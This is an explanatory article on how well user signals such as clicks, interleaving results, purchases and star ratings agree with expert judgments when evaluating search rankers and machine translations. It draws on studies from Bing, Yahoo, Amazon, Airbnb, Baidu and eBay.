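A short test shows the rise from 20,000 to 22,000 but ends before the fall to 15,840. It cannot show the loss of users, because the experimenters set the number of users in each group. That leaves the two other factors. Fewer queries per session can mean that people found their answers quickly or that they gave up. Kohavi and colleagues therefore recommend reducing queries per session only if users still complete their tasks.

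Bing preferred to measure sessions per user, reasoning that satisfied people come back more often. This is more sensible than counting queries, but people need time to change their habits, so a test may end before sessions per user has moved. Running the test longer doesn't always help, since Kohavi and colleagues found that the confidence intervals of several key Bing metrics did not shrink as an experiment went on. They also assume that a better experience eventually brings in more users, which they can't measure in an experiment. The accident demonstrated the short-term gain from bad results, but the long-term loss in the last row of the table remains a plausible prediction.

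Bing still counts revenue but weighs it against measures of user experience, including sessions per user, according to *Introduction and Motivation*, the opening chapter of a later book by Kohavi and two co-authors. The chapter describes a change that counted as a success because it greatly increased revenue without significantly harming the user-experience measures. A revenue increase like the one the bug caused should fail that check if users come back less often and the test runs long enough to detect it.

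Kohavi and colleagues also describe a click count that rose for purely technical reasons. Microsoft added code that ran whenever a user clicked a search result, which slowed the page slightly. Recorded clicks went up, although delays normally discourage users. Browsers report a click to the server while loading the next page, and some reports get lost. The extra delay gave more reports time to arrive, so the log captured more clicks even though users weren't clicking more.

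### Mixing two rankings in one list

Interleaving avoids much of the noise in comparisons between groups of users because every user sees results from both rankers. Joachims proposed it in 2002, and the arXiv.org team introduced a version called team-draft interleaving. The two rankers take turns adding their highest-ranked remaining result to a combined list, like captains picking teams for a friendly football match. A coin toss decides which ranker goes first whenever both have contributed the same number of results.

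Suppose ranker A returns the pages a, b, c, d and ranker B returns b, e, a, f.

| Turn | Who picks | Page | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A, by coin toss | a | First on A's list |
| 2 | B, whose team is smaller | b | First on B's list |
| 3 | B, by coin toss | e | Next on B's list |
| 4 | A, whose team is smaller | c | Next on A's list, since b is already on the page |

The user sees an ordinary results page with a, b, e and c, in that order, and doesn't know which ranker picked which page. If the user clicks only e, ranker B wins this search. If the user clicks e and c, each ranker gets one click, and the search counts as a tie. The ranker that wins more searches is the better one.

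The coin tosses correct for position bias. Someone who always clicks the first result without reading it will split their clicks evenly between the rankers, because each ranker fills the first position half the time. An impatient user or a difficult topic also affects both rankers equally. But interleaving only compares the rankers with each other, so it can't show whether both are good or both are terrible.

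The two sets of three rankers at arXiv.org gave six pairs to compare, and interleaving favoured the better ranker in all six. The probability of this happening by chance is 1 in 64. Clicks from the same users on the same site therefore did contain usable evidence of quality, which the eight statistics had not captured.

Team-draft interleaving is known to miss some differences in quality between rankers. Suppose x is the only useful page, ranker A returns a, b, x, and ranker B returns b, x, a. B is better because it places x higher. But in the draft, A first adds a and B adds b, in either order, which leaves x as the next choice for both. A coin toss decides which ranker gets credit for x, so the two tie in the long run.

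### Five pairs of rankers and 12,000 judged queries

The arXiv.org experiment had no expert judgments, and its damaged rankers were cruder than anything a company would consider releasing. In *Comparing the Sensitivity of Information Retrieval Metrics*, Radlinski and Craswell (2010) compared five pairs of rankers from the normal development of Bing, once with trained judges and once with interleaving.

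The judges had graded the top ten results for about 12,000 real queries on a five-point scale from "bad" to "perfect". To turn the grades into one score per ranker, the researchers used three formulas, of which the most important is NDCG@5, short for normalized discounted cumulative gain over the top five results. It adds up the value of those results, gives less credit to lower positions, and divides the total by the highest total possible for that query:

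NDCG@5 = (1 / N) × Σ (2^grade − 1) / log₂(position + 1)

The sum runs over positions 1 to 5, and N is the sum for an ideal ordering of the known results. If the grades run from 0 to 4, a perfect page gets 15 points and a page one grade lower gets 7. If a query has a single relevant page, a ranker scores 1 for putting it first, 1 / log₂ 3 ≈ 0.63 for putting it second and 1 / log₂ 6 ≈ 0.39 for putting it fifth. The ranker's final score is the average over all queries.

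For the interleaving tests, Radlinski and Craswell showed mixed lists to a small share of users until they had about 220,000 searches with clicks for each pair of rankers, or 190,000 in one case. Both columns of the table show the lead of the ranker that its developers expected to be better. A lead of 1.4 points in interleaving means that this ranker won 51.4% of searches.

| Pair | Lead in NDCG@5 (points out of 100) | Lead in interleaving (points above 50%) |
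|---|---|---|
| Major revision, A and C | 1.41 | 1.4 |
| Major revision, B and C | 0.83 | 1.2 |
| Major revision, A and B | 0.58 | 0.9 |
| Change to rare queries | 0.20 | 0.6 |
| Small change to parameters | 0.01 | −0.4 |

The two methods gave the same winner in four of the five pairs and ranked all five in the same order by size of difference. The correlation between the columns is 0.88 (p = 0.048).

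The correlation of 0.88 is very uncertain because it comes from only five points. The usual 95% confidence interval runs from about 0 to 0.99, and even that assumes the five comparisons are independent. Three of them are not, because they pair the same three rankers, so two of their NDCG leads must add up to the third (0.83 + 0.58 = 1.41). The agreement on the winners of the larger comparisons is more convincing than the exact correlation.

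### The pair on which clicks and judges differed

The last pair of rankers differed by a small change in the search engine's parameters that slightly affected many queries. Their NDCG@5 scores were practically equal, and even 10,000 judged queries were not enough to determine which was better. Interleaving showed a statistically significant preference for the version the developers had expected to be worse.

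The judgments hardly contradict the clicks here, since a lead of 0.01 points is too small to show which version is better. A second formula, mean average precision (MAP), which treats each page as either relevant or not, gave the developers' favourite a clearer advantage. It scored that version higher in about 85% of random samples of 10,000 queries, but the lead was not statistically significant in any of them. Radlinski and Craswell had no other standard for deciding which version was better. Users may have noticed an improvement that the judges' grades were too coarse to capture, or they may have preferred results with more attractive descriptions.

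The choice of formula also mattered for the rare-query pair. Once the sample of queries was large enough, the new version scored higher on NDCG@5 and MAP, but the old one scored higher on precision at 5, the share of relevant pages among the top five. All three formulas used grades from the same judges. The disagreement came partly from the cut-off for calling a page relevant, and it shrank when the researchers lowered that cut-off by one grade. Expert judgments therefore don't provide a single standard for comparing rankers until someone has chosen how to combine them. When the researchers counted each query once instead of each search, the correlation with interleaving was 0.91 for NDCG@5, 0.78 for MAP and 0.73 for precision at 5, but five pairs are too few to show that NDCG@5 is closer to users' preferences.

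Judges and users also respond to different changes. Between rankers A and C, NDCG@5 changed on 82% of queries, but users clicked a result that could distinguish the rankers in only 40% of searches. Most people who type "facebook" click the link to Facebook at the top and never notice changes below it, but a judge's grades reflect all of those changes. For a rarer query about the singer Shaun Cassidy and a television series, where the rankers placed a single Wikipedia page decided 19 of the 27 searches that had a winner.

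### What 50,000 searches are worth

Radlinski and Craswell also measured how much data each method needs. They repeatedly drew random samples of searches and checked how often a sample picked the same winner as the full data. Averaged over the five pairs, this happened 70% of the time with samples of 1,000 searches, 91% with 10,000 and 99% with 50,000. They conclude that 50,000 searches are about as reliable as 5,000 judged queries. This equivalence fits the three major revisions best. For the two small changes, the judges would have needed more than 10,000 queries.

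Grading ten results for each of 5,000 queries takes at least 50,000 grades, and more if the two rankers return different pages. One search by a user was therefore worth roughly as much as one grade from a trained judge. A search costs almost nothing, but it only helps compare the two rankers in the mixed list, whereas a company can reuse the grades for other rankers.

Large samples of clicks consistently gave the same winner in the pair where clicks and judges disagreed, but that consistency is not evidence that the clicks were right.

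The results became more consistent when the researchers gave more weight to clicks further down the page, and less consistent when they gave more weight to clicks at the top. This fits the Cornell finding that a click below a skipped result is better evidence of relevance than a click on the first result.

### A weaker result at Yahoo

Olivier Chapelle, Joachims, Radlinski and Yisong Yue extended the comparison to Yahoo in *Large-Scale Validation and Analysis of Interleaved Search Evaluation* (2012). They found a correlation of 0.70 between interleaving and the judges' scores. They tested the figure's stability with a bootstrap, which recalculates a result many times on random resamples of the data, and got an estimate of 0.42 ± 0.42, a range from no correlation to a strong one.

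The correlation at Yahoo may be weak partly because the rankers were close in quality, which makes noise lower a correlation more. So the Yahoo figure doesn't overturn the Bing result, but it does mean that 0.88 can't be quoted as the normal level of agreement. The evidence from all three search engines supports only the claim that interleaving usually finds the better ranker when the difference in quality is large. Nobody has shown that it agrees closely with experts when the difference is small.

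### Interleaving at Amazon and Airbnb

Large online shops now use interleaving on a far larger scale than these studies, but they check it against sales rather than expert judgments. In *Debiased Balanced Interleaving at Amazon Search*, Bi, Castells and colleagues (2022) repeated ten earlier A/B tests as interleaving tests to see whether both methods would pick the same winner when measuring revenue. Each test involved between 2.6 million and 54.2 million shopping sessions and lasted two to four weeks.

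A simple form of interleaving failed in three of the ten tests. In this form, the rankers take turns after a single coin toss, and a purchase counts for whichever ranker placed the product higher. Suppose ranker A returns a, b, c, d and ranker B inserts a new product, returning a, x, b, c. B gets credit only for x, while A gets credit for b, c and d, which B placed lower or left out. Neither gets credit for a. A shopper who picked products at random would therefore favour A three to one. Any new ranker that moves one product up also moves others down, so it starts at a disadvantage.

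Bi and colleagues corrected this by dividing each ranker's credit by its share of the opportunities. In the example, they would divide A's credit by 3/4 and B's by 1/4, so that the random shopper favors neither ranker. The corrected method agreed with the A/B test on the winner in all ten cases, and the correlation between the two sets of revenue differences rose from 0.53 to 0.89. It also needed about a sixtieth of the traffic.

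In two of the three failures, the uncorrected method gave the wrong winner and reached statistical significance sooner than the corrected method. Bi and colleagues could detect the error because they also had A/B tests. A company that relied on interleaving alone would have seen a clear result from millions of shoppers, with no A/B test to show that it was wrong.

A year later, the comparison covered 75 pairs of tests. *Interleaved Online Testing in Large-Scale Systems* (Bi, Li and colleagues, 2023) reports a strong linear relationship between the interleaving and A/B results. The two methods sometimes disagreed about the winner, but about as often as expected from random error. The paper slightly overstates this expected disagreement because its formula also counts cases in which both methods are wrong and therefore agree. If each method has a 30% chance of picking the wrong winner, they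 should disagree in 0.3 × 0.7 + 0.7 × 0.3 = 42% of cases, but the formula gives 51%. The difference is small when errors are rare.

In one example, interleaving with about 1% of the A/B test's sample predicted that a new ranker would lower one metric by 0.32%. The A/B test measured a drop of 0.15%, with an interval from −0.42% to 0.12%. The interleaving result was more precise, and the A/B test could not establish that the metric had dropped. The Amazon team also compared ten rankers in all 45 possible pairs and found no significant contradictions, such as A beating B, B beating C and C beating A.

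Airbnb has adapted interleaving to bookings, an even rarer signal. Its users typically travel only twice a year and may search for days before they book. Zhang, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *Harnessing the Power of Interleaving and Counterfactual Evaluation for Airbnb Search Ranking*, therefore credit rankers for bookings instead of clicks. When both rankers would pick the same listing next, it appears on the page but neither ranker can earn credit for it. Otherwise, their two picks appear as a pair in random order. Zhang and colleagues report that this method needs about a fiftieth of the traffic of an A/B test. They know about the blind spot of team-draft interleaving but have seen no problems from it in practice.

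In Airbnb's reported results, NDCG and the booking rate also often move in different directions. The company's offline tests score rankers on logged user actions, so the mismatch is between past and present user behaviour and is not evidence against expert judgments. The past behaviour covers only the listings that an older ranker showed.

These checks all compare one user signal with another. A purchase or a booking is better evidence than a click, since the customer has paid for the product. But revenue also rises if a ranking steers people towards more expensive products, and Bing's accident showed that it can rise in an A/B test because the search results are bad. Interleaving and an A/B test would then agree but both be wrong about quality. The Amazon and Airbnb results show that interleaving predicts the outcome of an A/B test quickly and with few resources. They don't show whether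 trained judges would choose the same rankers, and the Bing and Yahoo comparisons remain the more direct evidence on that.

### Searches that succeed without a click

The arXiv.org team expected more searches without a click when results got worse. That is a fair assumption on a site where people come to open papers. But on a general search engine, someone who looks up tomorrow's weather or the height of a mountain may read the answer on the results page and leave. Search researchers call this good abandonment, and it looks the same as giving up in a click log.

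AI summaries have made the problem much larger. In *Google users are less likely to click on links when an AI summary appears in the results* (2025), the Pew Research Center analysed 900 American adults' web browsing in March 2025. About 18% of their Google searches produced an AI summary. Users clicked an ordinary result on 8% of the pages with a summary and on 15% of the pages without one. They clicked a link inside the summary only 1% of the time.

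The summaries may not have caused the whole difference, because Google showed them more often for long queries and questions, where people might have clicked on fewer results anyway. Participants in the 2026 eye-tracking study spent more time on the AI overview than on the links, which could explain how summaries reduce clicks.

A missing click also doesn't prove that the summary was good. In the Pew data, people ended their browsing session after 26% of the pages with a summary, compared with 16% of the pages without one. Some had their answer, and others may have lost interest. Others may have believed a wrong summary, and in the log they would look the same as satisfied users. An expert who checked the summary against its sources could tell these cases apart.

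Interleaving does not solve this problem. Radlinski and Craswell counted only searches with at least one click, which left out searches that ended on the results page. If ranker A finds a page whose short description answers the question, the user reads the description and leaves, and A gets no credit. If ranker B finds a page with a vague description, the user has to open the page, and B gets the credit. Clicks can therefore favour the ranker that makes people work harder, much as query counts favoured Bing's faulty results.

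## Rankers trained on Baidu clicks and tested on expert labels

Interleaving cancels position bias by randomising what users see, but search companies also hold billions of clicks from ordinary results pages. If they knew how strongly position had affected those clicks, they could in principle remove the effect and train a ranker on the corrected data, an approach called unbiased learning to rank. Researchers tested it mostly on simulated clicks until 2022, when the Chinese search engine Baidu released a very large set of real click logs with expert labels. On the Baidu data, the usual corrections made rankers better at predicting clicks but did little to bring their rankings closer to expert judgments.

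### Dividing clicks by the chance of being seen

The standard model assumes that people click a result if they examine it and find it relevant, and that the two chances are independent:

P(click) = P(position examined) × P(result relevant)

Suppose users examine page A's position 80% of the time and page B's position 20% of the time. Page A gets 24 clicks per 100 showings, and page B gets 10. The model estimates A's relevance as 0.24 / 0.80 = 0.30 and B's as 0.10 / 0.20 = 0.50, so B scores higher although it gets fewer than half as many clicks.

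Joachims, Swaminathan and Schnabel (2016), in *Unbiased Learning-to-Rank with Biased Feedback*, used this idea to train rankers. Their method, inverse propensity weighting, divides each click by the probability that the user examined its position. A click on A then counts as 1.25 clicks and a click on B as five, which gives weighted totals of 30 for A and 50 for B per 100 showings. These totals are right on average but noisy, because one accidental click on B also counts as five, so researchers often cap the weights.

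The correction is only as accurate as the examination rates. If users really examined B's position 40% of the time, B's relevance would be 0.25 and A would be the better page.

### Estimating how often users look

The Cornell researchers used an eye tracker to see which results people looked at, but a search company cannot do that for millions of users. It also cannot work out where people looked from click rates at each position alone, because a good search engine puts the best pages first. The top positions attract clicks both because people look there and because the pages are better.

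Comparisons are fairer when they use pages that have appeared at several positions for the same query, for example during A/B tests. If a page is clicked 24% of the time it is shown in first place and 6% of the time in fifth, users presumably examine fifth place a quarter as often. These ratios are enough for ranking, because multiplying every examination rate by the same number doesn't change the order of the corrected scores.

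If each page always appears in the same position, more data will not help separate examination from relevance. B's click rate of 10% fits an examination rate of 20% and a relevance of 0.50 just as well as it fits 50% and 0.20. Hager, Zoeter and de Rijke (2025), in *Unidentified and Confounded?*, work out when a widely used type of model can separate the two. Either some pages must move between positions, with enough moves to connect all positions in a chain, or pages with similar features must appear at different positions. A feature is any measured property of a page and query, such as how often the query's words occur on the page.

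A good search engine can also magnify the errors of an imperfect model. Suppose the engine ranks trustworthy websites first, using a trust score that the new ranker doesn't have. Those websites get extra clicks that the ranker's features can't explain, so training attributes some of the extra clicks to position. The correction then discounts clicks at the top too heavily. Hager and colleagues simulated this by withholding 36 of 136 features from the model, and the error grew as the search engine randomised its results less. Models that matched the simulated users exactly did not have this problem.

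### Baidu's click logs and expert labels

*A Large Scale Search Dataset for Unbiased Learning to Rank* (Zou, Mao and colleagues, 2022) introduced the dataset, Baidu-ULTR. It contains 1.2 billion searches from April 2022, with the results Baidu displayed, their positions and the users' clicks. To protect privacy, the team replaced the text with numbers from a private dictionary, so researchers cannot directly apply a ready-made language model to it.

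For a separate sample of 7,008 queries, experts labelled 397,572 query-page pairs. They followed an 80-page guideline and graded each page from 0 to 4. A page that meets the user's requirement gets a 2, one that is also timely gets a 3, and one that is also authoritative gets a 4. When experts disagreed, the final label was the one they chose most often. About 55% of the pages got a 0, and only 714 got a 4.

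The click logs and the expert labels cover different kinds of pages. The logs contain little beyond the top ten results, since only 1.1% of searches went further. For the expert labels, Zou and colleagues took the first 30 candidates that Baidu's system retrieved for each query, then every thirtieth candidate down to number 990. Users would never have seen most of these pages.

The team trained rankers on the clicks with four different corrections and with none, then scored their rankings against the expert labels using DCG@10. This is NDCG over the top ten results without the division by the best possible total, so it can exceed 1. Uncorrected clicks gave a score of 6.17 and the corrections gave 6.18 to 6.24.

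Hager, Deffayet and colleagues (2024), in *Unbiased Learning to Rank Meets Reality*, found that these scores were worse than chance, since putting the labelled pages in random order scores about 6.69. They also found that one of the corrections had used examination rates from a software library instead of estimating them from Baidu's users, and that about a fifth of the logged results were placeholders with no useful content.

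### Better click predictions, much the same rankings

Hager and colleagues removed the placeholders and ran a more careful comparison. They trained small neural networks on 1.8 million searches and tested them on 6,985 of the expert-labelled queries, repeating each configuration five times. Four ways of estimating examination rates gave similar results and showed that attention was concentrated at the top of the page, so there was a bias to correct.

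They varied the features and the loss function, the formula for the error that training is meant to reduce. A pointwise loss treats each result separately, a listwise loss compares the results on a page, and LambdaRank compares pairs of results, giving more weight to those that affect the ranking score more. The table shows DCG@10 for rankers that used features from the researchers' own language model.

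| Loss function | Uncorrected clicks | Corrected clicks |
|---|---|---|
| Pointwise | 7.55 | 7.44 to 7.66 |
| Listwise | 7.84 | 7.89 |
| LambdaRank | 8.23 | 8.22 |

No correction raised the score by more than 0.11, and the only statistically significant improvement was 0.05, for one of the two listwise methods. Inverse propensity weighting with the pointwise loss made the ranking significantly worse. Without any correction, switching from the pointwise loss to LambdaRank added 0.69. Using the researchers' own language-model features instead of the ones Baidu had released added 1.66.

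The corrections did improve click prediction, which the team measured only for the pointwise methods. The measure was the average probability (a geometric mean) that a model assigned to what the user did. It rose from 80.2% to as much as 80.8% with the researchers' own features, and from about 78% to 80% with the other two sets of features. Gains of this size are harder to achieve than they look, because users click only about 8% of displayed results and any model can predict most non-clicks.

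BM25, a formula from the 1990s, outperformed all the click-trained rankers. It scores a page by how often it contains the words of the query, with more weight for rare words, and it reached 9.54 without using clicks. One set of rankers had the BM25 score among its inputs and could have matched that result by ranking pages on that score alone. The best of them reached 7.81 after training on clicks, so learning to predict clicks had moved their rankings away from the experts' order.

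The results were more erratic when Hager and colleagues trained whole language models on clicks, with one model per method. With a pointwise loss, one correction raised DCG@10 from 7.25 to 7.46, but inverse propensity weighting lowered it to 6.30. With a listwise loss, the model trained on uncorrected clicks scored 8.48, and the models trained with the two corrections scored 7.45 and 7.80. Here too the best ranker used uncorrected clicks, but with only one model per method, it is unclear how much of the variation was due to chance.

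### A wrong model of how people click

One explanation is that users' behaviour is more complicated than the examination model allows. Whether people notice a result depends on more than its position, and surrounding results also influence clicks. Zou and colleagues suggest that logs from a good search engine may be less biased than the simulations assumed, so that a standard correction overshoots.

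The winning entry in a 2023 competition on the Baidu data used other page features as well as position to model whether users examined a result. *Multi-Feature Integration for Perception-Dependent Examination-Bias Estimation* reports a DCG@10 of up to 10.25, but on a different subset of the expert labels, so the score isn't comparable with those above. According to Hager and colleagues, the competitors didn't compare their rankers with versions trained on uncorrected clicks, so it's unclear how much the correction contributed.

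The improved click predictions don't prove that the examination model was right, because two very different combinations of examination and relevance can predict the same clicks, as page B showed. Hager and colleagues consider such confusion unlikely on Baidu because their four estimates of examination agreed. But they acknowledge that Baidu probably did not move pages between positions at random. If it showed a page higher when the context made it more relevant, for instance, all four methods could count some of that extra relevance as an effect of position.

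Other logs give some support to this concern. Yu, Bi and colleagues (2025), in *Can LLM Annotations Replace User Clicks for Learning to Rank?*, trained rankers on about 260,000 queries from the Chinese search engine Sogou and tested them on expert labels. Rankers trained with a common position correction scored 0.866 on NDCG@10, while those trained on uncorrected clicks scored 0.867. Three other methods are designed to keep position estimates from absorbing relevance. The best of them raised NDCG for the first result alone from 0.699 to 0.725. Yu and colleagues conclude that separating relevance from position matters more than correcting for position. The evidence for this is limited to the top of the page, since the three methods scored between 0.866 and 0.868 over ten results.

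### Pages that users never saw

The difference between the logged pages and the test pages may explain more than the choice of correction does. A ranker trained on top-ten results learns to choose among pages that are mostly acceptable. In the Baidu test, it also has to rank many useless pages low, though it rarely saw such pages in training. BM25 is well suited to that task because a page without the query's words is usually useless. BM25's high score therefore doesn't show that users and experts would disagree about pages both had seen.

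Yu and colleagues found signs of this problem in the Sogou data. When they added known irrelevant pages to the training data, click-trained rankers became better at recognising irrelevant pages and ordering relevant ones. The team had checked only ten such pages by hand, so the finding is preliminary.

They also compared clicks with labels from a language model as training data, again using expert labels as the standard. On a private set of Baidu logs, the results depended on how common the query was:

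| Queries | NDCG@10, trained on clicks | NDCG@10, trained on LLM labels |
|---|---|---|
| Frequent | 0.627 | 0.620 |
| Medium | 0.638 | 0.654 |
| Rare | 0.571 | 0.621 |

Yu and colleagues argue that most results for a frequent query are on topic, so they differ in quality and authority, which clicks reflect better than a language model's reading of the text. A simpler contributing cause is that frequent queries collect more clicks, so averaging removes more of the noise. Either way, clicks on common queries contain information that experts also value.

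*RewardRank* (2025) trains on whether users clicked anything in a list from the Baidu logs, rather than on each result separately. It reports a record DCG@10 of 8.42, versus 8.23 for the best of Hager's small rankers. But Hager's language model trained on uncorrected clicks had already reached 8.48, and BM25 scores well above both.

In *Bayesian Rational Search Engine User*, Ma (2026) learns rankings from how far down the page people look. In this model, a searcher inspects results from the top and stops when the best one so far stands out enough that looking further isn't worth the effort, or when the page seems too poor to continue. Going on to the fifth result therefore reveals something about the first four, even without a click. With the same features and searches, Ma finds that rankings learned from inspection depth agree more closely with Baidu's experts than rankings learned from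 clicks. If this holds up, click-trained rankers disagree with experts partly because they rely on clicks alone. The model also implies that a better search engine collects less of this information, because satisfied users stop near the top.

### Searchers as the gold standard

The remaining explanation is that experts and searchers want different things. Zou and colleagues admit that their guideline may conflict with users' judgments on some queries. For a medical question, users may care most about whether a page is correct and authoritative, but the general guideline ranks a timely page above an authoritative one. The 80-page guideline includes many exceptions but doesn't cover every case.

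Microsoft has measured how far hired judges' views differ from searchers' own. *Large Language Models can Accurately Predict Searcher Preferences* (Thomas, Spielman and colleagues, 2023) describes feedback from Bing users who marked results of their own searches as good, neutral or bad. Some were employees or contractors doing their normal searches, and others were members of the public. They gave the feedback at or near the time of the search, so they knew what they had been looking for. Their feedback yielded about 2.5 million pairs of results in which the searcher preferred one to the other, from about fifty countries.

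The researchers then checked how often other judges preferred the same result.

| Judges | Accuracy compared with typical crowd workers | Relative cost |
|---|---|---|
| Typical crowd workers | – | 1 |
| Best crowd workers, trained and closely supervised | +19% | 5 |
| Microsoft employees, mainly metrics specialists | +24% | 8 |
| GPT-4 | +28% | 1/20 |

Training and supervision made hired judges agree more with searchers, but even the specialists did not do as well as the language model. Some of the errors were probably systematic. Thomas and colleagues give the example of judges who don't realise that a query is meant to lead to a particular website, and so rate that site too low. Hiring more judges with the same misunderstanding would not correct this. A ranker that served searchers better could score worse on the judges' labels as a result.

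Microsoft published only relative figures, so the table doesn't show how large the disagreement was. If typical crowd workers were right on 60% of pairs, the employees were right on about 74%, but if the crowd workers were right on 70%, the employees were right on 87%. GPT-4 also had an advantage, because the team chose its instructions by testing which version best matched searchers' feedback. Its four-point lead over the employees is therefore weak evidence that it understands searchers better in general.

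Searchers can also be wrong. Thomas and colleagues note that attractive captions and unreliable pages can sway them. Microsoft staff review the queries and results in the collection. Someone who marks a medical page as good knows whether it answered their question but may not know whether the answer was correct.

The Bing results make it plausible that some of the Baidu rankers' apparent failures reflect the experts' mistakes about what users wanted. They do not show that clicks would have been a better guide, because Bing's searchers deliberately judged the results, and Thomas and colleagues did not compare those judgments with clicks. The Baidu data cannot settle the question either, because only 12.7% of the expert-labelled queries appear in the logs that Hager and colleagues used for training, and most of the labelled pages were too far down for anyone to click. A direct test would need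 clicks, expert labels and the searcher's own judgment of the same results.

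## Star ratings of translations on eBay

The shopping site eBay let shoppers rate its machine translations of product titles from one to five stars, so it didn't have to infer their opinions from clicks, as search companies do. Kreutzer, Khadivi and colleagues (2018), in *Can Neural Machine Translation be Improved with User Feedback?*, compared those stars with expert judgments and used them to train a translation system. The stars had no measurable relation to the experts' ratings, and training on them worked no better than training on shuffled stars. Training on the words shoppers typed into the search box worked better, although no expert checked the resulting translations.

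The study predates translation by large language models, and eBay had disabled the star ratings by the time Kreutzer finished her thesis in 2020. But the main difficulty, finding out what shoppers mean by their ratings, does not depend on the type of translation system.

### Two ratings per title

A Spanish shopper who opened the page of a product listed in English saw a translated title. Hovering over the title showed the original, five stars and a request to rate the translation. eBay collected about 148,000 ratings of 69,412 titles translated from English to Spanish, an average of just over two per title, though two thirds of the titles had only one. The average rating was five stars for 40,064 titles, or 58%.

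The researchers received only the average star rating for each title, so they could not correct for harsh or generous shoppers or check whether shoppers agreed with each other.

Three bilingual annotators, whom Kreutzer and colleagues call experts, rated a balanced sample of 1,000 titles on the same scale. Unlike the shoppers, they had written instructions. A title with important information missing or wrong could get at most two stars, and one with only minor information missing or wrong got three. A title with all the information got four stars, or five if it also read well. The experts' average ratings had almost no rank correlation with the shoppers' (−0.05). But the experts also hardly agreed with each other (kappa = 0.12).

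Three other annotators then had the easier task of marking whether they agreed with the user rating shown with each translation. The majority agreed with 42.3% of a balanced sample of 2,000 ratings. The annotators were more consistent with each other than in the earlier task, with a kappa of 0.45. They tended to accept high ratings and reject low ones.

This pattern would also appear if the stars were random and most translations were good. Annotators who approve of 80% of all titles would then accept about 80% of the five-star ratings and reject about 80% of the one-star ratings. So the pattern may not mean that shoppers' high ratings were trustworthy and only their low ones were not.

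The 42.3% figure also doesn't describe the whole log, where high ratings are much more common than in a balanced sample. For example, if the annotators endorsed 80% of five-star ratings and 33% of all others, they would endorse 42% of a sample with equal numbers of each rating, but about 60% of a log in which 58% of the ratings are five stars.

### Noisy experts are not the whole explanation

The experts' disagreement could partly explain this result, but a rough calculation suggests that it is not the only cause. If one expert's ratings have a reliability of 0.12, the average of three has a reliability of about 0.29. By the attenuation formula, a signal that perfectly matched what the experts had in common would have a correlation of √0.29, or 0.54, with their average rating. A signal with a true correlation of 0.3 would reach 0.16. With 1,000 titles, the margin of error around the observed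 −0.05 is only about 0.06, which is too small to explain the gap.

The kappa of 0.12 probably understates how reliably the experts ordered the titles, because it counts ratings of four and five as the same amount of disagreement as ratings of one and five. If the experts were more reliable than the kappa suggests, their disagreement is even less likely to explain the near-zero correlation.

Allowing for ordinary noise in the shoppers' ratings as well still doesn't explain the low correlation. If a single star rating had a reliability of 0.1, the average of two would have a reliability of about 0.18, and a true correlation of 0.8 would appear as 0.18. The stars must have been noisier than that, or shoppers were rating something other than what the experts rated. This matters to a company comparing two translation systems, because averaging more ratings reduces only the noise. It is impossible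 to tell which explanation is right from the correlation or from the log, which contains only averages.

The correlation also doesn't show that the experts were right. The paper illustrates the disagreement with a packet of bean seeds listed as "BEAN BUSH THREE COLOURS: YELLOW BERGGOLD, PURPLE KING AND GREEN TOP CROP". eBay translated this as "Bean Bush tres colores: Amarillo Berggold, púrpura y verde Top Crop King". Shoppers gave the translation one star, while the experts gave it an average of 4.66. The annotators in the second task called the shoppers' rating incorrect.

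But the translation has serious faults. It leaves "Bean Bush" in English, so a shopper who knows only Spanish may not learn that the packet contains beans. It also moves "King" from the purple variety to the green one, which turns Purple King and Top Crop into "purple and green Top Crop King". The experts were instructed to give two stars to a title that leaves important information untranslated. They may have taken "Bean Bush" for a brand name, but even then one star is arguably closer to the right rating than 4.66.

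### What else shoppers may have rated

Kreutzer and colleagues list several influences on the star ratings other than translation quality. Shoppers saw a photograph beside the title and may have rated the product, or their satisfaction with the purchase, instead of the translation. Some may have given false ratings on purpose, and others may not have known enough English to compare the translation with the original. The titles are mostly strings of keywords, so it is often unclear what a good translation would look like, which made the task hard for experts too.

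The researchers could not test these explanations with the ratings they had. eBay could have tested whether photographs influenced the ratings by showing the same translation with different pictures to randomly chosen shoppers.

The wording of the rating question may have been part of the problem. Slator's *Facebook Patents Alternative to 'Expensive' BLEU* describes a patent that Facebook received in 2019 for measuring translation quality from user behaviour. Its inventors found that people asked to "rate" a translation often gave inconsistent answers because they did not know what to base the rating on. Asking whether the translation was usable or understandable gave more consistent results, though the article gives no numbers.

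Professional evaluations also have safeguards that the star ratings lacked. eBay's guide, *Human Evaluation of Machine Translation*, recommends mixing in items that professionals have already judged and removing judges who do badly on them. A site can't easily screen customers this way, and because the log contained only average ratings, the researchers couldn't filter out unreliable raters afterwards.

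### Training on real and shuffled stars

A signal that looks useless on individual product titles might still help a system that learns from tens of thousands of them. Kreutzer and colleagues tested this with a translation model trained on 2.7 million sentence pairs, including parliamentary debates and film subtitles but no product titles. They measured its progress on 1,000 titles with BLEU, the most common automatic score for translations at the time.

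BLEU compares the output with a reference translation. It calculates what share of the output's single words also occur in the reference, then does the same for sequences of two, three and four words:

BLEU = 100 × brevity penalty × (p₁ × p₂ × p₃ × p₄)^(1/4)

Here p₁ to p₄ are the four shares, and the brevity penalty lowers the score of outputs shorter than the reference. If the reference is "blue cotton shirt for men" and the output is "blue cotton shirt for boys", the shares are 4/5, 3/4, 2/3 and 1/2, and the score is 67. The correct alternative "men's shirt in blue cotton" scores zero because it shares no three-word sequence with the reference. Researchers pool the counts over a whole test set, which reduces the effect of such cases, but BLEU still measures similarity of wording rather than quality.

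The first training method used the stars as a reward, making translations with above-average ratings more likely and those with below-average ratings less likely. In other runs, the researchers trained the model to imitate the logged translations, either ignoring the stars or using them only to select titles.

| Training data | Use of the stars | BLEU |
|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | – | 28.38 |
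| All rated titles | Reward | 28.19 |
| All rated titles | Reward, after shuffling | 28.19 |
| Titles with five stars | Selection | 34.35 |
| Random selection of the same size | None | 34.16 |
| All rated titles | None | 34.47 |

Training on the real star ratings gave the same score as training on shuffled ones, slightly below that of the starting model. The same method had learned from simulated ratings, but those came directly from reference translations and contained no human noise. The test therefore rules out a strong signal in the stars, but not a weak one.

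Keeping only the titles with five stars produced a gain of six points. A random selection of the same size did almost as well, and using every title did slightly better. None of the differences between these three runs is statistically significant, so the gain isn't evidence that shoppers had picked out the good translations. The gain came from training on product titles translated by eBay's existing system, which differed from the debates and subtitles the model had been trained on before.

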